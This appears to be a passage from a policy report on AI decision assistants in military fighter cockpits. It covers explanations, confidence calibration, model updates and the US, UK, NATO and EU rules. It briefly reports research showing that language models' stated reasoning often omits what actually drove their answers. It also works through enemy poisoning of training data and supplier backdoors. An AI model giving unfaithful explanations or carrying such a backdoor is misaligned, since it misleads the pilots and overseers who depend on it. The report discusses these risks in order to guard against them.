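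Fewer published tests have involved pilots. In September and October 2025 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) put 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator with AIR-DA, a digital assistant developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing. Each pilot faced three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without it, while researchers recorded gaze, decisions, workload and situation awareness, partly to learn how much information about the AI pilots need to trust it. DLR (2025) was still evaluating the data that November. The comparison should show whether the assistant helps. It is less suited to showing how much explanation is enough, because DLR describes only one version of the assistant, so that answer will depend heavily on what the pilots said afterwards.

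### What EASA asks of an explanation

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets objectives for explanations to the end user of AI that assists with decisions or shares tasks with people. These objectives are more specific than most publicly available military guidance.

An explanation must be clear, unambiguous and relevant. EASA considers it relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision is appropriate. It suggests six things an explanation might contain: the goal, the assumptions and context behind the training, the way the system usually reasons, the features of the situation it analysed, the trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. A pilot could not absorb all six while a missile site is tracking the aircraft. The briefing should cover the training background and the usual reasoning, so that in the cockpit the assistant only has to show the goal, the deciding feature of the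 situation and perhaps the data source.

The level of detail of an explanation should depend on the user's expertise, the time available and the user's trust in the system. EASA warns that a long explanation loses its value if the user can't absorb it, and that the user may not understand enough from one that is too short. The developer can set the level in advance, let the pilot choose it, or have the system adapt it to the situation within fixed limits.

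EASA observes that users may accept less detail from a system they trust and want more from one they don't. This is a doubtful guide for design, because a display that followed it would show the least evidence to pilots who trust the assistant too much, and they need it most. It is safer to decide how much to show based on the time available and how serious a mistake would be.

EASA calls what users learn in training "latent explainability", because they can later use it to work out for themselves why the system acted. The system should inform the crew before it takes an action that affects the conduct of the flight. For example, a system that can lower the undercarriage should tell the crew before doing so, because that changes how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, the explanation can come after the action. The user should also be able to request more detail, as the pilot in the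 Cognitive Cockpit's script does with "More info pressurisation".

The explanation must also be valid, which is the hardest requirement to meet with a neural network. EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives on content, detail and timing, but for validity it gives a single sentence and no method.

EASA also expects developers to monitor whether the system's inputs remain within the conditions it was designed for and whether its confidence is at the expected level. Training must cover what to do when either check fails, and users must learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act. EASA notes that an explanation that reveals a malfunction won't increase the user's trust. This is desirable, because the pilot should trust a faulty assistant less.

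### Five grades of prominence

Even a well-chosen explanation is useless if the pilot doesn't notice it. The Cognitive Cockpit therefore gave each message one of five grades of prominence: background, hinting, influencing, directing and compelling. The software could deliver messages through the helmet display, the panel and a voice that seemed to come from a particular direction.

Taylor and colleagues proposed matching the grades to the pilot's condition. A pilot who was disoriented without knowing it would get hinting or influencing messages if there was time, and directing or compelling ones if the pilot had to become aware at once. A pilot who knew of the problem but was struggling with it would get directing or compelling messages. One who could not recover would get compelling messages, such as "Brace, brace".

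In the script, "Missile left, unknown" is a compelling message. The voice repeats it because the pilot is looking down at the failed chaff system. "Option jam" and "Check altitude" are directing messages. The advice to consider dropping the external tanks appears in one of the three quieter grades, and the pilot never responds to it.

Changes of authority level also appear in the quieter message grades, even the move from level 3 to level 4, which reverses the effect of the pilot's silence. A message's grade should depend on what happens if the pilot misses it, so such a change should be graded at least "directing".

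A prominent alert can also make the pilot think the assistant is more certain than it is. Suppose the assistant estimates a 30 per cent chance that a missile is approaching. A compelling alert is justified because missing a real missile would be so dangerous, but the pilot may mistake urgency for confidence. The word "possible", or a broken outline around the symbol, would show the uncertainty and take the pilot little extra time to absorb.

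### One change of route, shown three ways

In this fictional example, a fighter is flying home at low level when the assistant detects a missile site ahead. The assistant recommends turning west around the site. Its second choice is to stay on course and fly lower, behind a ridge. The percentages are the assistant's estimates of how likely each choice is to be the safer one.

| Display | Reading time | What the pilot can catch | What stays hidden |
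|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn west" | 0.5 s | A conflict with something in view, such as the wingman | Whether there is any good reason to turn |
| "Turn west. Missile site ahead" | About 1.3 s | A false premise, if the pilot knows better | How close the choice was |
| "Turn west. Missile site ahead. 70%. Next, stay low, 30%" | 2.5 s | A close choice that the pilot's own knowledge could change | A missing option, or an error behind both figures |

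If the briefing had mentioned a decoy in that valley, a pilot who was given the reason for the turn could connect it to the decoy and stay on course. A pilot given only the instruction would turn, because nothing in it points to the decoy. The percentages would not help, since the assistant calculated both on the assumption that the site was real, and the pilot might even ignore the briefing because of a high figure.

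Now suppose the site is real, but the pilot has just heard that the tanker has gone home. The turn west uses more fuel. If the figures are 52 and 48 per cent, the pilot gives up almost no safety by staying low. If they are 95 and 5, it makes sense to turn and deal with the fuel later. The reason is the same in both cases, so only the third display lets the pilot tell them apart.

None of the displays shows an eastern route that the assistant discarded because of a hidden limit. The third display also takes two and a half seconds to read, but the eight-second case allows only two for understanding. The extra half second would use up all the pilot's spare time.

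If there is room for only one addition, the reason is usually the better choice, because it describes the world and the pilot can compare it with what else they know. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) provides some experimental support, finding that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This also fits the icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. The runner-up is worth adding when the pilot has more time. Some of the airline pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study benefited from recommendations that challenged their own ideas. Similarly, a pilot who already favours staying low can see from the runner-up how that idea compares.

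### Calibration

A percentage helps only if it is calibrated, which means that of all the advice marked 80 per cent sure, about 80 per cent proves right. Testers can check this by grouping past advice by the figure displayed. Here are invented results for 200 recommendations:

| Confidence displayed | Recommendations | Proved right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 79% |
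| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The first two groups are well calibrated. In the last, the assistant was wrong 15 times when a calibrated one would have been wrong two or three times. This is the worst place for the error, because pilots are least likely to check advice marked 95 per cent. A common summary is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

gap = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|.

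In this case the overall gap is about 7 percentage points, which seems tolerable, but the gap in the last group is 25 points. An air force should therefore ask for each group's results, especially those of the most confident group.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. This assistant was right in 145 of 200 cases, or 72.5%. If it displayed "72.5%" beside every recommendation, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the pilot couldn't use that number to decide which recommendations to check.

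Pilots can't check calibration from their own experience. If a well-calibrated assistant gives ten pieces of advice marked 95 per cent, there is still about a 9 per cent chance that two or more will be wrong. Testers need hundreds of cases in which they know whether the advice was right. They often can't know this for a choice of route, because nobody flies both routes against the same enemy. They can much more easily find out afterwards whether there was a missile site. A confidence figure is therefore more trustworthy when attached to the fact ("missile site ahead, 70%") than to the choice ("turn west, 70%"), even if the pilot would rather have a figure for the choice.

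Calibration also depends on where the assistant is used. Suppose that advice marked 90 per cent is right 93 per cent of the time against familiar radars and 63 per cent against unfamiliar ones. If one radar in ten is unfamiliar during testing, the advice is right 90 per cent of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. In a war where half the radars are unfamiliar, it is right only 78 per cent of the time. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and others tested several ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty and found that calibration worsened as the data moved further from the training data. Enemies have good reason to keep some radar modes hidden until a war starts, so an assistant's confidence is likely to be least reliable at the start of the war.

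### When the reason isn't the real reason

A rule-based assistant can display the rule it applied. Because a neural network has no such rule, developers use a separate method to estimate which factors influenced its output, or have a language model explain it in words. Either explanation can sound right without reflecting what drove the output.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network. Some methods still highlighted much the same areas after the researchers erased what the network had learned by randomizing its settings. A language model's explanation of its answer can also be misleading. In 2023 Miles Turpin and others gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern.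 Newer models may do better, though Anthropic found in 2025 that when its Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

In the route example, the network might recommend west because most of the routes it trained on turned west in similar terrain, while the display gives the missile site as the reason. Testers can check for this by deleting the site from the input and running the network again. If it still recommends west, the site probably wasn't the reason. This test can mislead when there are two sites, either of which would justify the turn. Deleting only one doesn't change the recommendation, even though both matter, so testers also have to delete both at once.

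Explanations can also persuade when they shouldn't. Gagan Bansal and others reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Fluent speech from a language model could strengthen that effect, and automation bias is already a problem with much plainer advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) leaves open whether conversation helps drone operators think or encourages them to rely on the AI when they shouldn't. It notes that an operator who ignores a genuine jamming alert may lose the drone, while one who believes a false alert gives up the mission for nothing.

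Every item on the display takes attention. Suppose that ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that displaying reasons lets the pilot catch four more of the wrong ones. If the extra reading also makes the pilot approve six of the 90 right recommendations too late, displaying reasons does more harm than good unless a wrong action is at least one and a half times as harmful as a missed one. The balance differs by task, so the same assistant might display reasons for routes but not for flares.

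### Simple limits and outside checks

Designers can avoid some of these problems by showing the pilot less about the network and more about its limits. A message such as "Unknown radar type" or "No traffic data" takes under a second to read and doesn't require explaining the network's reasoning. Clear limits might also make people more willing to accept the assistant. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey in which two-thirds of aviation professionals rejected at least one of eight imagined uses of AI. Their concerns included how developers define a system's operating conditions.

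Software can compare a radar signal with the types used in testing and warn the pilot when it matches none of them. It will not warn about a decoy that copies a familiar signal well. Pilots therefore need to learn before the flight that the absence of a warning means only that the input resembles the test data, not that the advice is right.

Conventional software can also check the advice without explaining it. A separate program can calculate whether the western route clears the terrain, leaves enough fuel and stays within the aircraft's limits, and block the recommendation if it doesn't. A regulatory notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) refers to safety monitors of this type, which engineers build with traditional techniques to keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds. Engineers can test such a monitor thoroughly, and it leaves the pilot less to check. But like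 the automatic limits on the X-62A, it can't judge tactics, so the reason and the runner-up are most useful for judging that part of the advice.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when action is needed and have the means to take it. It warns that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. An assistant creates this illusion when it gives a reason the pilot cannot check, because the reason makes approval feel informed without helping the pilot catch a mistake.

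In the debrief, pilots can learn which of the assistant's reasons and figures to trust. They can use the recording to compare its advice with what happened, look at the options it discarded, and note the kinds of situation in which it was confident but wrong. Procter and Rouncefield's *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that British air traffic controllers build trust in this way, from shared experience of how a tool behaves in particular circumstances rather than from one judgement about the whole tool. A squadron that kept such a record could, for example, brief its pilots that the assistant is dependable on fuel but often mistakes one type of radar for another. On the next flight, a pilot would then know to double-check if the assistant reported a "new radar".

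## Learning and updates once the assistant is in service

A squadron's notes on the assistant's weak spots are useful only while the assistant keeps making the same mistakes. If engineers retrain it to stop confusing two types of radar, pilots who still double-check every "new radar" report will waste time. If the retraining also makes the fuel estimates unreliable, pilots who go by the old notes will still trust them.

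Four kinds of change can have this effect. They differ in who can find out about the change and who can approve it.

| Kind of change | Example | Who can know | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during the flight | The assistant adjusts how it classifies radars after each one it meets | Perhaps nobody until engineers study the recording | Nobody can approve the particular change, only the learning method beforehand |
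| Adapting to one pilot | Shorter messages for a pilot who answers quickly | The pilot, if the assistant lists its changes, but probably not a wingman | An authority sets limits, and the pilot accepts changes within them |
| Retraining between missions | A new version the morning after an unfamiliar radar appears | Engineers who compare the versions, and pilots if someone briefs them | An approval authority, perhaps with a shortened procedure |
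| Replacing the model across a fleet | A new release twice a year | Engineers, testers and every squadron that reads the change notes | The airworthiness authority and the air force |

In-service learning changes how the assistant responds to the same data. If a wingman reports a missile site and the assistant adds it to the map, the assistant has new data but hasn't learned, because it still treats any site on the map as it did before. In a neural network, learning usually means adjusting the weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a model with fixed weights can still answer differently depending on its conversation history. To keep such an assistant's responses from changing in this way, designers have to clear or fix its stored memory as well as freeze its weights.

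An assistant that adapts to its pilot does little harm if it changes only how it presents messages, but changing its advice is riskier. Suppose a pilot refuses ten defensive turns in a row and the assistant stops suggesting them. The pilot may have good tactical reasons or a bad habit, and the refusals alone don't show which. A sensible rule would let the assistant adapt its wording and timing but not its recommendations, and let the pilot see and reset any changes.

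### Why aviation prefers a frozen model

A frozen model is a trained model that stays the same in service until a tested new version replaces it. Aviation authorities prefer frozen models because test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. If a model completes 300 test runs without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate in similar conditions is below about 1 per cent. If the model then adjusts its own weights, it will probably behave much as before, but the 300 runs tested the earlier version and don't establish the failure rate of the changed one.

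An assistant trained on new data may also have forgotten tasks it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), who work at a US Navy aircraft centre, warn of this in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*. They still argue that deployed models have to adapt to keep performing well in unfamiliar situations, and they propose a framework for doing this safely.

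Civil regulators have been more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once deployed, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA is concerned that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Developers may still use data recorded in service to train a later version.

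EASA's 2024 concept paper likewise covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially limit models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models trained without labels to level D. The paper leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced the agents on the X-62A and Gripen. The proposed third issue, on which comments closed in August, adds it, but EASA's announcement of that issue does not mention learning in operation.

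The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. The draft described in their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) allows only supervised learning on the ground, up to level C, and treats a deployed model like any other software, which either qualifies or does not. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and at that point the two bodies aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

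Military authorities often borrow civil software standards, but these would currently give them little help with an agent that flies a fighter. Its training by reinforcement learning and the harm it could do both put it outside the draft standard. Freezing the agent would not solve this, because it would still have been trained by reinforcement learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues give a far more modest example of a successful agreement with the FAA. Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to certify a small level D neural network that suggests cruising altitudes, with the pilot always making the decision.

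### An update from recording to cockpit

Suppose the assistant keeps mistaking an enemy search radar for the tracking radar of a missile site, and a squadron asks for a correction. Engineers begin by collecting recordings of the signals, the assistant's advice and the pilots' responses. These data are one-sided because they cover only the routes pilots flew.

Someone then has to label each recording with the radar's true type. Intelligence may take weeks to confirm the type. A pilot's account is available the same day but is less reliable, so the quality of the debrief matters.

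MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building a debriefing tool called ARCADE, short for Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine. It combines pre-mission information with flight data and lets pilots ask about a combat drone's behaviour as if the drone's pilot were in the room. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says pilots could find the answers in the raw data, but a debrief may raise dozens of questions. The laboratory has delivered a prototype to the Air Force's experimental drone unit for testing. ARCADE was built for drones, but the same approach could work for an assistant aboard a crewed fighter.

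The time saved is a plausible benefit, but the laboratory has not published figures on how often ARCADE's answers are right. Andrew Heier, who leads the work, acknowledges that it has the same problems as public language models, including hallucinations (made-up statements), and that commercial models don't use pilots' language. A wrong answer could mislead everyone at the debrief. If engineers also used it as a label, they would train the error into the next version, so labels should come from the recordings, not from ARCADE's answers.

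Once the new examples are labelled, the engineers retrain the model on a mixture of new and old ones to reduce forgetting. They then run regression tests, which repeat old cases to check that nothing has stopped working. Rare cases are harder to test this way than common ones. If there are only 20 recordings of a certain radar and the new version gets all of them right, it could still plausibly fail on about 14 per cent of such signals.

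Simulation can produce thousands of variations on those 20 recordings, but they all depend on the same assumptions about how the radar works. Engineers also have to test the model on the aircraft's own computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that moving a model from the powerful machines used for training to much more limited avionics can introduce subtle differences. Under EASA's approach, even a new processor for the same model requires an analysis of which tests to repeat.

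Before the new version controls anything in flight, it can run in "shadow mode", receiving live data while the old version remains in use. Airbus's Acubed division can send new code from its office to a test aircraft in the air to run in this mode, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. Engineers can then examine every case where the two versions' outputs differ. But shadow mode doesn't show how a pilot would respond to the new advice, so pilots also need to try the update in flight.

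After those flights, someone independent of the developers approves one specific version. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the records that should accompany it, which let an auditor trace it back through its training runs to the original data. The squadron then briefs its pilots and keeps the old version ready to reload. Reloading the old version also changes how the assistant behaves, so pilots who have adjusted to the new one need another briefing. Engineers also have to check that the old version still works with any other software that has changed since.

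### How fast test programmes have changed software

In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 X-62A flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. This shows that engineers can revise an aircraft's AI quickly. The line count doesn't measure how much the AI's behaviour changed, because retraining can transform a network without changing any code. The team had a safety pilot and automatic trips to protect against a bad software version. A squadron without these protections would need more testing before each flight.

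DARPA's later programme, AI Reinforcements, uses the VENOM F-16s to test several agents and aims at combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. DARPA says the programme will continue to improve the "speed and predictivity" of model development, but it has not said how many changes the team makes between flights. Predictivity presumably means how well simulations predict results in the air. It may matter more than speed, because a simulator that predicts flight well could replace some of the test flights that slow approval. In July 2026 the outgoing programme manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

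### When a better model makes a worse team

An update can pass all its tests, improve accuracy and still lead to more mistakes in the cockpit. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this risk. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

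Suppose testers give both versions the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 85 | 15 |

The update raises accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent over 1,000 cases. The new version is right in 855 of the 900 cases the old version got right, so its score is 855/900, or 0.95. A pilot who had learned when the old version was wrong would have checked those 100 cases, trusted the other 900 and let no errors through. With the new version, the same habits would let 45 errors through, and 85 of the 100 checks would be unnecessary.

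Real pilots don't know the assistant that well. Let *c* be the share of the old version's errors that a pilot caught, and assume the pilot keeps the same habits and catches none of the new errors. The pilot misses 100(1 − *c*) errors before the update and 45 + 15(1 − *c*) after it. The update therefore makes things worse for the pilots who knew the old version best, those who caught more than about 47 per cent of its errors. A pilot who caught 80 per cent of the old errors goes from missing 20 to missing 48, while one who caught 20 per cent goes from missing 80 to missing 57.

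A score of 0.95 also looks better than it is, because the score can't fall far when both versions are accurate. The new version makes only 60 errors, so even if they were all new, the score would be 840/900, or 0.93. A squadron would learn more from the share of the new version's errors that are new, which here is 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers in a game. An AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not, with 80 per cent accuracy. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed, which was always correct but earned nothing. Always accepting would have averaged zero, so workers made money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Team scores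 improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did introduce them, teams scored lower than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent.

Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule, and workers learned the result of every decision immediately. A pilot who avoids a supposed missile site may never find out whether it was there, so relearning could take much longer in a squadron. But an air force can tell its pilots what has changed.

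The researchers also tested ordinary retraining with models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. For each task, they trained one model on 200 examples and then a new one on 5,000. The new models were all more accurate, but their compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. The first models were weak and the increase in data was large, so updates to a mature assistant would probably score higher. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

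The models in those experiments were tiny by current standards, but researchers later found the same problem in larger ones. In 2021 Sijie Yan and others at Amazon studied "negative flips", cases that an image classifier gets right before an update and wrong after it, and reduced them with a training method based on a similar idea to the penalty. In 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and others at Apple found such flips when one language model replaced another, and cut them by up to 40 per cent with a small additional model.

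*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) instead tailored the penalty to each user. The best tailoring improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 13 per cent on average, but results varied widely, and some methods made it about a fifth worse for some users. Tailored updates would also give each pilot in a formation a slightly different assistant.

### What an update should bring with it

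Several proposed requirements follow from these problems. The assistant should not learn in flight without approval, and the pilot should be able to see which version is running and read short notes on what has changed. Significant changes should trigger new tests, another legal review and refresher training. The aircraft should keep records that let investigators reconstruct a decision.

"Significant" needs a definition. In the example, accuracy rose by only four percentage points, but the answers in 130 of the 1,000 cases changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changed answers, with more weight on those that could lead to the loss of an aircraft, would be a better measure of significance than the change in accuracy or the number of lines of code.

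Change notes help only if pilots can remember them. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned an assistant's error patterns more easily when the errors depended on fewer features and were not random. If two updates are equally accurate, the better choice may therefore be the one whose new errors can be described in one line, such as "confuses search and tracking radars at long range".

Refresher training can then concentrate on those errors. A pilot who gets 20 recommendations per flight needs 50 flights to see 1,000, and meets a new error about once per flight, often without finding out. An instructor could show the pilot ten such errors in an hour in the simulator.

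EASA's concept paper treats recording as necessary for monitoring safety and investigating accidents. If an assistant changes often, each recording must include the version number, and the air force must keep old versions so that investigators can run the recorded data through the version that was in use. If the assistant learned in flight, the aircraft would also have to store every intermediate state of the model.

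US acquisition rules do not yet ensure much of this. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) follows an imaginary AI project through the planning steps of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. It finds weak or missing instructions on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain, and handling drift, the decline in performance as conditions move away from the training data. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but each programme office has to interpret them for itself.

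### An enemy who also changes

Testing takes time, and an enemy can change its radars and tactics in the meantime. If the enemy changes something important every 30 days and an update takes 20, the assistant is out of date two-thirds of the time. Cutting the update to five days reduces that to one-sixth. A frozen model can therefore become dangerous as the enemy changes, which is the strongest military argument for adapting quickly.

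New enemy radars are a much better reason to update the assistant quickly on the ground than to let it learn in the air. A first encounter with a new radar gives the assistant one example and no reliable label, so it has little to learn from. The pilot can report the radar by data link, and assistants on other aircraft can mark the area as dangerous without changing their models. Air forces already update libraries of enemy radar signals separately from the software that uses them.

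Retraining can also be faster if the regression tests are ready to run overnight and the authority has approved a limited type of change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar procedure for medical AI. A manufacturer describes its planned changes and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application each time. An air force could allow overnight retraining of the part that recognises radars, for example, but not of the part that chooses manoeuvres. Until the correction is ready, pilots would sometimes have to fly with an assistant they know is wrong about something, but a warning not to trust it on that subject can reach them within an hour.

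### Corrupted data

Faster updates also leave less time to notice that an enemy has influenced the training data. Suppose that 40 of 50 recorded transmissions of a signal came from live missile sites, so the assistant puts the chance of a live site at 80 per cent. The enemy then sends the same signal from 50 places without missiles. After retraining on all 100 recordings, the assistant's estimate falls to 40 per cent. Checking the labels would not reveal the trick, because they are all correct. When war starts, the enemy can transmit only from the live sites, and the assistant's estimate will be far too low.

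Engineers can look for this by training one version with the recent data and one without, then asking an intelligence analyst to explain any large difference between the two. They can also limit how far a single batch of recordings can lower the estimate for a serious threat. In-flight learning would bypass both safeguards.

Corruption can also come from a supplier. Lugo and Davis warn that a pre-trained model can carry a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave in response to a particular trigger. Regression tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because they would have to include the trigger. Lugo and Davis therefore call for a record of where each model and dataset came from. Once someone discovers the problem, the record at least shows which aircraft are affected.

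### Different versions in one formation

During an update, some aircraft will have the new version before others. If 60 per cent of a fleet has it and aircraft join formations of four at random, about 84 per cent of formations will contain both versions. Updating one squadron at a time would avoid most of this mixing, but in war, aircraft from different squadrons and countries often fly together. Pilots also change aircraft, so a pilot who flew with the new version on Monday may have the old one on Tuesday.

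Two assistants running different versions might respond to the same missile warning by recommending that their aircraft turn towards each other. To prevent this, each aircraft could send its version number over the data link, and ground crews could keep both versions loaded so that the formation can choose one before take-off.

However, assistants running the same version also tend to make the same errors. If all four mistake the same radar for a missile site, their agreement may persuade the pilots that the site is real. With mixed versions, one assistant might give a different answer, and the pilots would have a reason to check. Mixed versions are useful when the pilots have minutes to discuss a choice of route, but a single version is safer for automatic manoeuvres close to other aircraft.

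## Rules and responsibility for decisions made with the assistant

If four assistants running the same software version mistake a crane lorry for a missile launcher and their pilots attack it, people may die because of an error introduced long before the flight. Few rules at the end of 2026 deal directly with that case. Most cover either weapons that choose their own targets or AI in general, and neither kind fits an assistant that advises a pilot well.

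### What five texts require

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (November 2024), on "dependable" AI, puts a 2022 policy into practice. NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021, and the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The oldest text, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons.

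| Text | Human judgement | Understanding | Disengagement | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Interfaces "readily understandable to trained operators" | "Clear procedures" for switching functions on and off | The US armed forces |
| JSP 936 and the 2022 policy | "Appropriate human oversight" | Outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | "Clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | The UK Ministry of Defence |
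| NATO's principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" | Allies, as a political commitment |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Oversight by competent people with authority | Overseers who understand "capacities and limitations" | A "stop" button or something similar | Nobody, if the use is purely military |
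| Article 36 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | States that have joined the Protocol |

The word "appropriate" leaves most of the difficult questions unanswered. None of these texts specifies how many seconds a pilot needs for a judgement to count, or how many wrong recommendations the pilot should be able to catch.

### How the US directive treats advice

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find, identify and prioritise potential targets and point them out. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapon systems.

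| What the assistant does | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a diversion airfield | Probably outside the directive | No |
| Marks a vehicle as a launcher and lets the pilot decide | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Jams a radar without asking | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Shoots down an incoming missile unless the pilot stops it | Supervised defence of a crewed aircraft | No |
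| Attacks a launcher that it chose itself | Autonomous | Yes |

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide in a senior review whether to approve a system before formal development, and a similar group of three decides again before fielding. An assistant that marks targets is exempt from this review, but it still needs realistic testing, a legal review and an understandable interface.

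The assistant counts as semi-autonomous, and so gets only light review, as long as the pilot keeps control over the choice of target. The directive sets no minimum time for that choice, so the assistant stays in this category even if the pilot approves everything on the display without checking each target.

Agreements made before take-off can move an assistant into the stricter, autonomous category. Choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as the operator selecting targets, but choosing a model of tank doesn't. An assistant told to "attack those three launchers" is therefore semi-autonomous, while one told to "attack any launcher of this type in the valley" is autonomous. An agreement like the one for chaff could not extend to weapons without a senior review.

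The judgement that the directive requires need not happen at the moment of firing. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the requirement as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, a commander who assesses the area and sends the aircraft may have supplied enough judgement. The Pentagon can also waive the senior review in urgent cases, and since the 2026 defence act it has had to tell Congress within 30 days when it does. This reporting rule helps little with an advisory assistant, which is not subject to the review and so needs no waiver.

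### Pressure to change the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but a published update is hard to find, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum also calls for all national security AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. This requirement is broad enough to cover an assistant that only gives advice about fuel.

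Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours a wider definition that covers the software commanding a weapon as well as the weapon itself, but only if that software can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This change would make little difference if the software can only mark targets and the pilot has to approve every attack.

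In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further and require guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influences" decisions on the use of force, including recommendations to engage. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change".

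The Senate committee's draft covers the cockpit in more detail. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that covered systems would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The military would also keep a central record of failures and near misses. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

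### Britain, NATO, the EU and Article 36

JSP 936 covers more than the American directive because it applies to all AI in British defence, including AI that is not part of a weapon. It would cover a British assistant that only suggested diversion airfields. Ministry staff must follow it as an internal order, but it is not a law that a victim could rely on in court. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the policy behind it refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. Each project must therefore decide how much human involvement is needed in a decision that takes four seconds.

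NATO's principles also cover AI that only advises, but the alliance cannot enforce them. They are most useful as a common language when allies buy equipment together or fly in the same formation.

The EU AI Act's detailed, enforceable requirements do not apply to a combat aircraft's assistant, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. If a company sold the same assistant for airliners, the exemption would no longer hold, but aviation safety law would govern it instead of most of the Act. It is a pity that neither fighter pilots nor airline pilots benefit directly from the Act's explicit requirement that developers help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

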